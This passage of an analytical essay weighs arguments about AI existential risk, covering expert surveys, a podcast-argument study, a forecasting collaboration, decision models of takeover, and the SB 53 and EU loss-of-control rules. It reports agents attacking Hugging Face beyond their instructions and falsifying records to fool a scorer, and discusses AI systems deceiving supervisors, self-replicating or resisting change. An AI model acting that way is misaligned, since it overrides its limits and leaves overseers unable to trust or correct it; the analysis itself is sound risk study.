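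Field's abstract rounds the first figure differently, to 78%. At least 20% of the sample must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people overstate the risk, two views that are consistent. People who accepted the statement about goals also tended to accept the one about off switches, although neither implies the other. This suggests that many of them base both beliefs on one general picture of AI, so if that picture is wrong, both beliefs may be wrong.

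The abstract also reports that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which is too low. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea fairly well or well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Among those who were more familiar with it, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their worry may explain their familiarity. Field also gave participants short passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, and their views barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, since a five-minute reading is unlikely to change much.

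Field's percentages are a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. He emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom he recruited from a fellowship he took part in. It also came before the long-running agents and the incidents of 2026, which could have changed some answers.

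Koçak and colleagues analyzed the arguments that guests made on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to identify 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82%.

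The models then looked for the root of each contradiction, a disagreement that would remain even if the two speakers settled their others. About 40% of the roots were claims about causes, such as whether a world with many good AIs could recover from one bad one. Another 26% were forecasts, such as whether AI's abilities will grow gradually. Present facts made up 19% of the roots, although they accounted for 39% of the premises in these arguments. Only 11% of the roots concerned values, so people who disagree about the risk mostly want the same outcome but expect different things to happen.

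Koçak and colleagues sum up this debate as "design" against "emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as designed by engineers, who can therefore anticipate what it will do. A recurring argument among them is that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because it did not evolve. Pessimists see AI as the product of a process whose results its makers can't fully foresee. Their most common argument, made by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. In Carlsmith's calculation, a reader who accepts the design view will give low figures to step 3 and probably to step 5, while one who accepts the emergence view will give both higher figures.

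Across all the topics Koçak and colleagues studied, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with less than a tenth of their claims about present facts. This fits the idea that people often rely on beliefs about control and benevolence without defending them. The results depend on language models to infer the missing premises, but two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The speakers were Lex Fridman's guests, who aren't a representative sample of experts. The 9,182 pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

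In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts on particular dangers and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people with opposing views for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%.

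Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. If the groups had been arguing about near-term facts, such answers should have narrowed it much more. Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their finding that causal beliefs and forecasts matter more than values.

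The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40% when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger of the institute, also emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. These sceptics expect serious trouble to take much longer to arrive, but they don't assume that AI will always be controllable or benevolent. A small risk that continues for centuries can add up. The figures describe these two groups and not experts as a whole, because there were only 22 participants and the institute chose them because they disagreed.

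### The opposite assumption

People can also make unsupported assumptions that raise their estimate of risk. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that authors often took AI's agency for granted. Many compared AI with a human rival, and a considerable share made the loss of control depend on consciousness, self-awareness or sentience, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them. Some shifted without explanation from discussing existing AI to discussing a vaguely defined general intelligence. Almost none discussed the chips, electricity, money and political support that such a system would need.

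Carlsmith's calculation shows how much this assumption matters. If we treat steps 1 and 2 as certain and change nothing else, his estimate nearly doubles from 5.1% to 9.9%. If we also treat steps 3 and 4 as certain, by assuming that AI will have bad goals and seek power on a large scale, it rises to 38%. An author who assumes a powerful, hostile agent and then calculates how likely people are to survive it has already assumed the answer to most of the question.

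Bareis and colleagues also object to the calculations themselves. They argue that putting numbers on guesses about the future makes the guesses look precise and turns their authors into "experts". Claiming that a measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a certain percentage also implies that somebody ought to adopt it, even if the percentage is little more than a guess. This criticism applies to many estimates, including the illustrative ones above. Carlsmith's repeated warnings only partly address it, because people who quote his 5% often leave the warnings out.

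Their greatest concern is that politicians and the public can only follow so many issues, so time spent on a possible superintelligence isn't available for the dominance of a few technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the actual agonies of the present. Mueller's scepticism about machine autonomy leads him to a similar view. They also point out that companies which warn about uncontrollable AI while building and selling it gain attention from the warning. The harms they describe are already happening, whereas the catastrophe may never happen, so those who want resources to prevent it ought to show that the danger is credible.

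The review shows that many academic papers argued badly, but it doesn't show that loss of control is implausible. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases in September 2024 and left out books, blogs and papers without peer review, where much of the technical debate takes place. Their criticism of papers that rely on consciousness also doesn't apply to Carlsmith, whose argument requires only that AI can plan and understand power. He gives his first two steps a combined probability of 52%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after the review came out, didn't need consciousness to go beyond their instructions. That attack supports some claims about agency that earlier authors had only assumed, but not their claims about superintelligence.

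The two sets of problems also overlap more than the review acknowledges. A rule that makes a company disclose what its AI can do, or lets outsiders inspect it, could help prevent both discrimination and loss of control. Where officials have to choose which problems to address, one reason to favor present harms is that they are certain. The case for spending on loss of control depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is.

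### What is at stake when people assume benevolence

Growiec and Prettner try to compare that possible loss with the wealth AI could bring. Their decision tree gives the formula

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄,

where the four probabilities are that AI surpasses people at every economically valuable task (*p*₁), takes over (*p*₂), has bad goals from the start (*p*₃), or has good goals that later go wrong (*p*₄). They illustrate it with several combinations of figures.

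| Outlook | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | *p*(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No idea about any of it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| People will probably keep control | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| AI will probably take over but be good | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Both control and good goals are almost certain | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Growiec and Prettner chose these values to match the published guesses of well-known people, but warn readers not to attribute the individual values to those people. The first three outlooks give similar risks for very different reasons and call for different precautions. Someone with the second outlook should care most about keeping control, while someone with the third is relying almost entirely on the AI's goals.

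If *p*₃ is zero in the third row but *p*₄ stays at 0.1, the risk falls only from 15% to 8%, because the AI's goals could still go wrong later.

Whether a risk of this size is worth taking depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner measure this with a standard formula,

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where *C* is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Extinction has a value of zero. If θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/*C*. People who consume ten times the minimum then have a value of 0.9, and even unlimited wealth could only raise it to 1.

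A much simpler version of the model has a single choice between staying at 0.9 and letting an AI take over, which leads to extinction with probability *p* and unlimited wealth otherwise. The full model follows consumption over time. In the simple version, the takeover is worth 1 − *p*, so it is the better choice only if *p* is below 10%. Someone should accept if they are 95% sure that the AI would be benevolent, but refuse if they are 85% sure. People who assume that AI is always benevolent set *p* to zero, so they should hand over control as soon as they can and spend nothing on making the AI safer.

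The result is very sensitive to θ. When θ is 1, the value is the natural logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit. If consumption rose from 10 to 10,000 times the minimum, the value would rise from about 2.3 to 9.2, and it would be rational to accept an extinction risk of up to 75%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. They conclude that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might choose not to develop such AI if the risk can't be removed. With lower values of θ, the growth can be worth the risk, but the planner would still pay a large amount for safety.

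Economists have rarely applied this kind of formula to human extinction, and Growiec and Prettner call doing so "uncharted territory". People may be willing to gamble with their own income or even their own lives but not with everyone's survival. Growiec and Prettner also assume that explosive growth requires a takeover. The choice would be much easier if people could get most of the benefits while keeping control.

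Even an AI that cared only about human welfare could be bad for many people, because welfare has more than one definition. If it maximised the total, it might fill the world with people whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised the average, Growiec and Prettner warn, it would have a reason to keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. If it cared only about the worst-off person, it would redistribute everything until all were equal. Some people would object strongly to each of these futures, so people have to decide what would count as good goals before anyone can set *p*₃ to zero.

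### The risks that disappear from policy

If officials treat AI only as a tool, they can still regulate most of its dangers, including wrong diagnoses, discrimination, fraud, surveillance and help with making weapons. In each case, they can look for a person or company that made a mistake or meant harm. But they would overlook the risks of a system that hides its actions from its supervisors, copies itself to other computers or resists attempts to change it, so they would have no reason to require tests for deception or plans for regaining control. Rules for separate fields such as medicine and banking probably wouldn't cover these risks. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they weren't working in either field, and no customer was using them.

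An official who believed that AI will always be controllable would have reason to keep some of these rules, since people who can control a system may still fail to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the July attack on this kind of failure. An official who believed that AI will always be benevolent might drop even those rules, because an AI that always treats people well needs no restraint.

Some lawmakers have written loss of control into their rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer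 or user. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage these risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it doesn't seem to meet the law's definition of a loss-of-control incident. The agents also tried to falsify their records, but they were mainly trying to fool a scorer, so it is debatable whether this would count as deceiving the developer.

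The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four main risks. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must report serious cybersecurity breaches, so an incident may have to be reported even if nobody is hurt.

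Bareis and colleagues see the growing influence of existential risk on policy as a problem. They criticise the alarmist framing of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and quote a description of AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Their objection applies less to SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, and also covers harm that people do with AI. Neither SB 53 nor the European code assumes that AI will escape human control. A developer that signs the code and thinks its model can't escape can conclude that the risk is acceptable, but must give its reasons.
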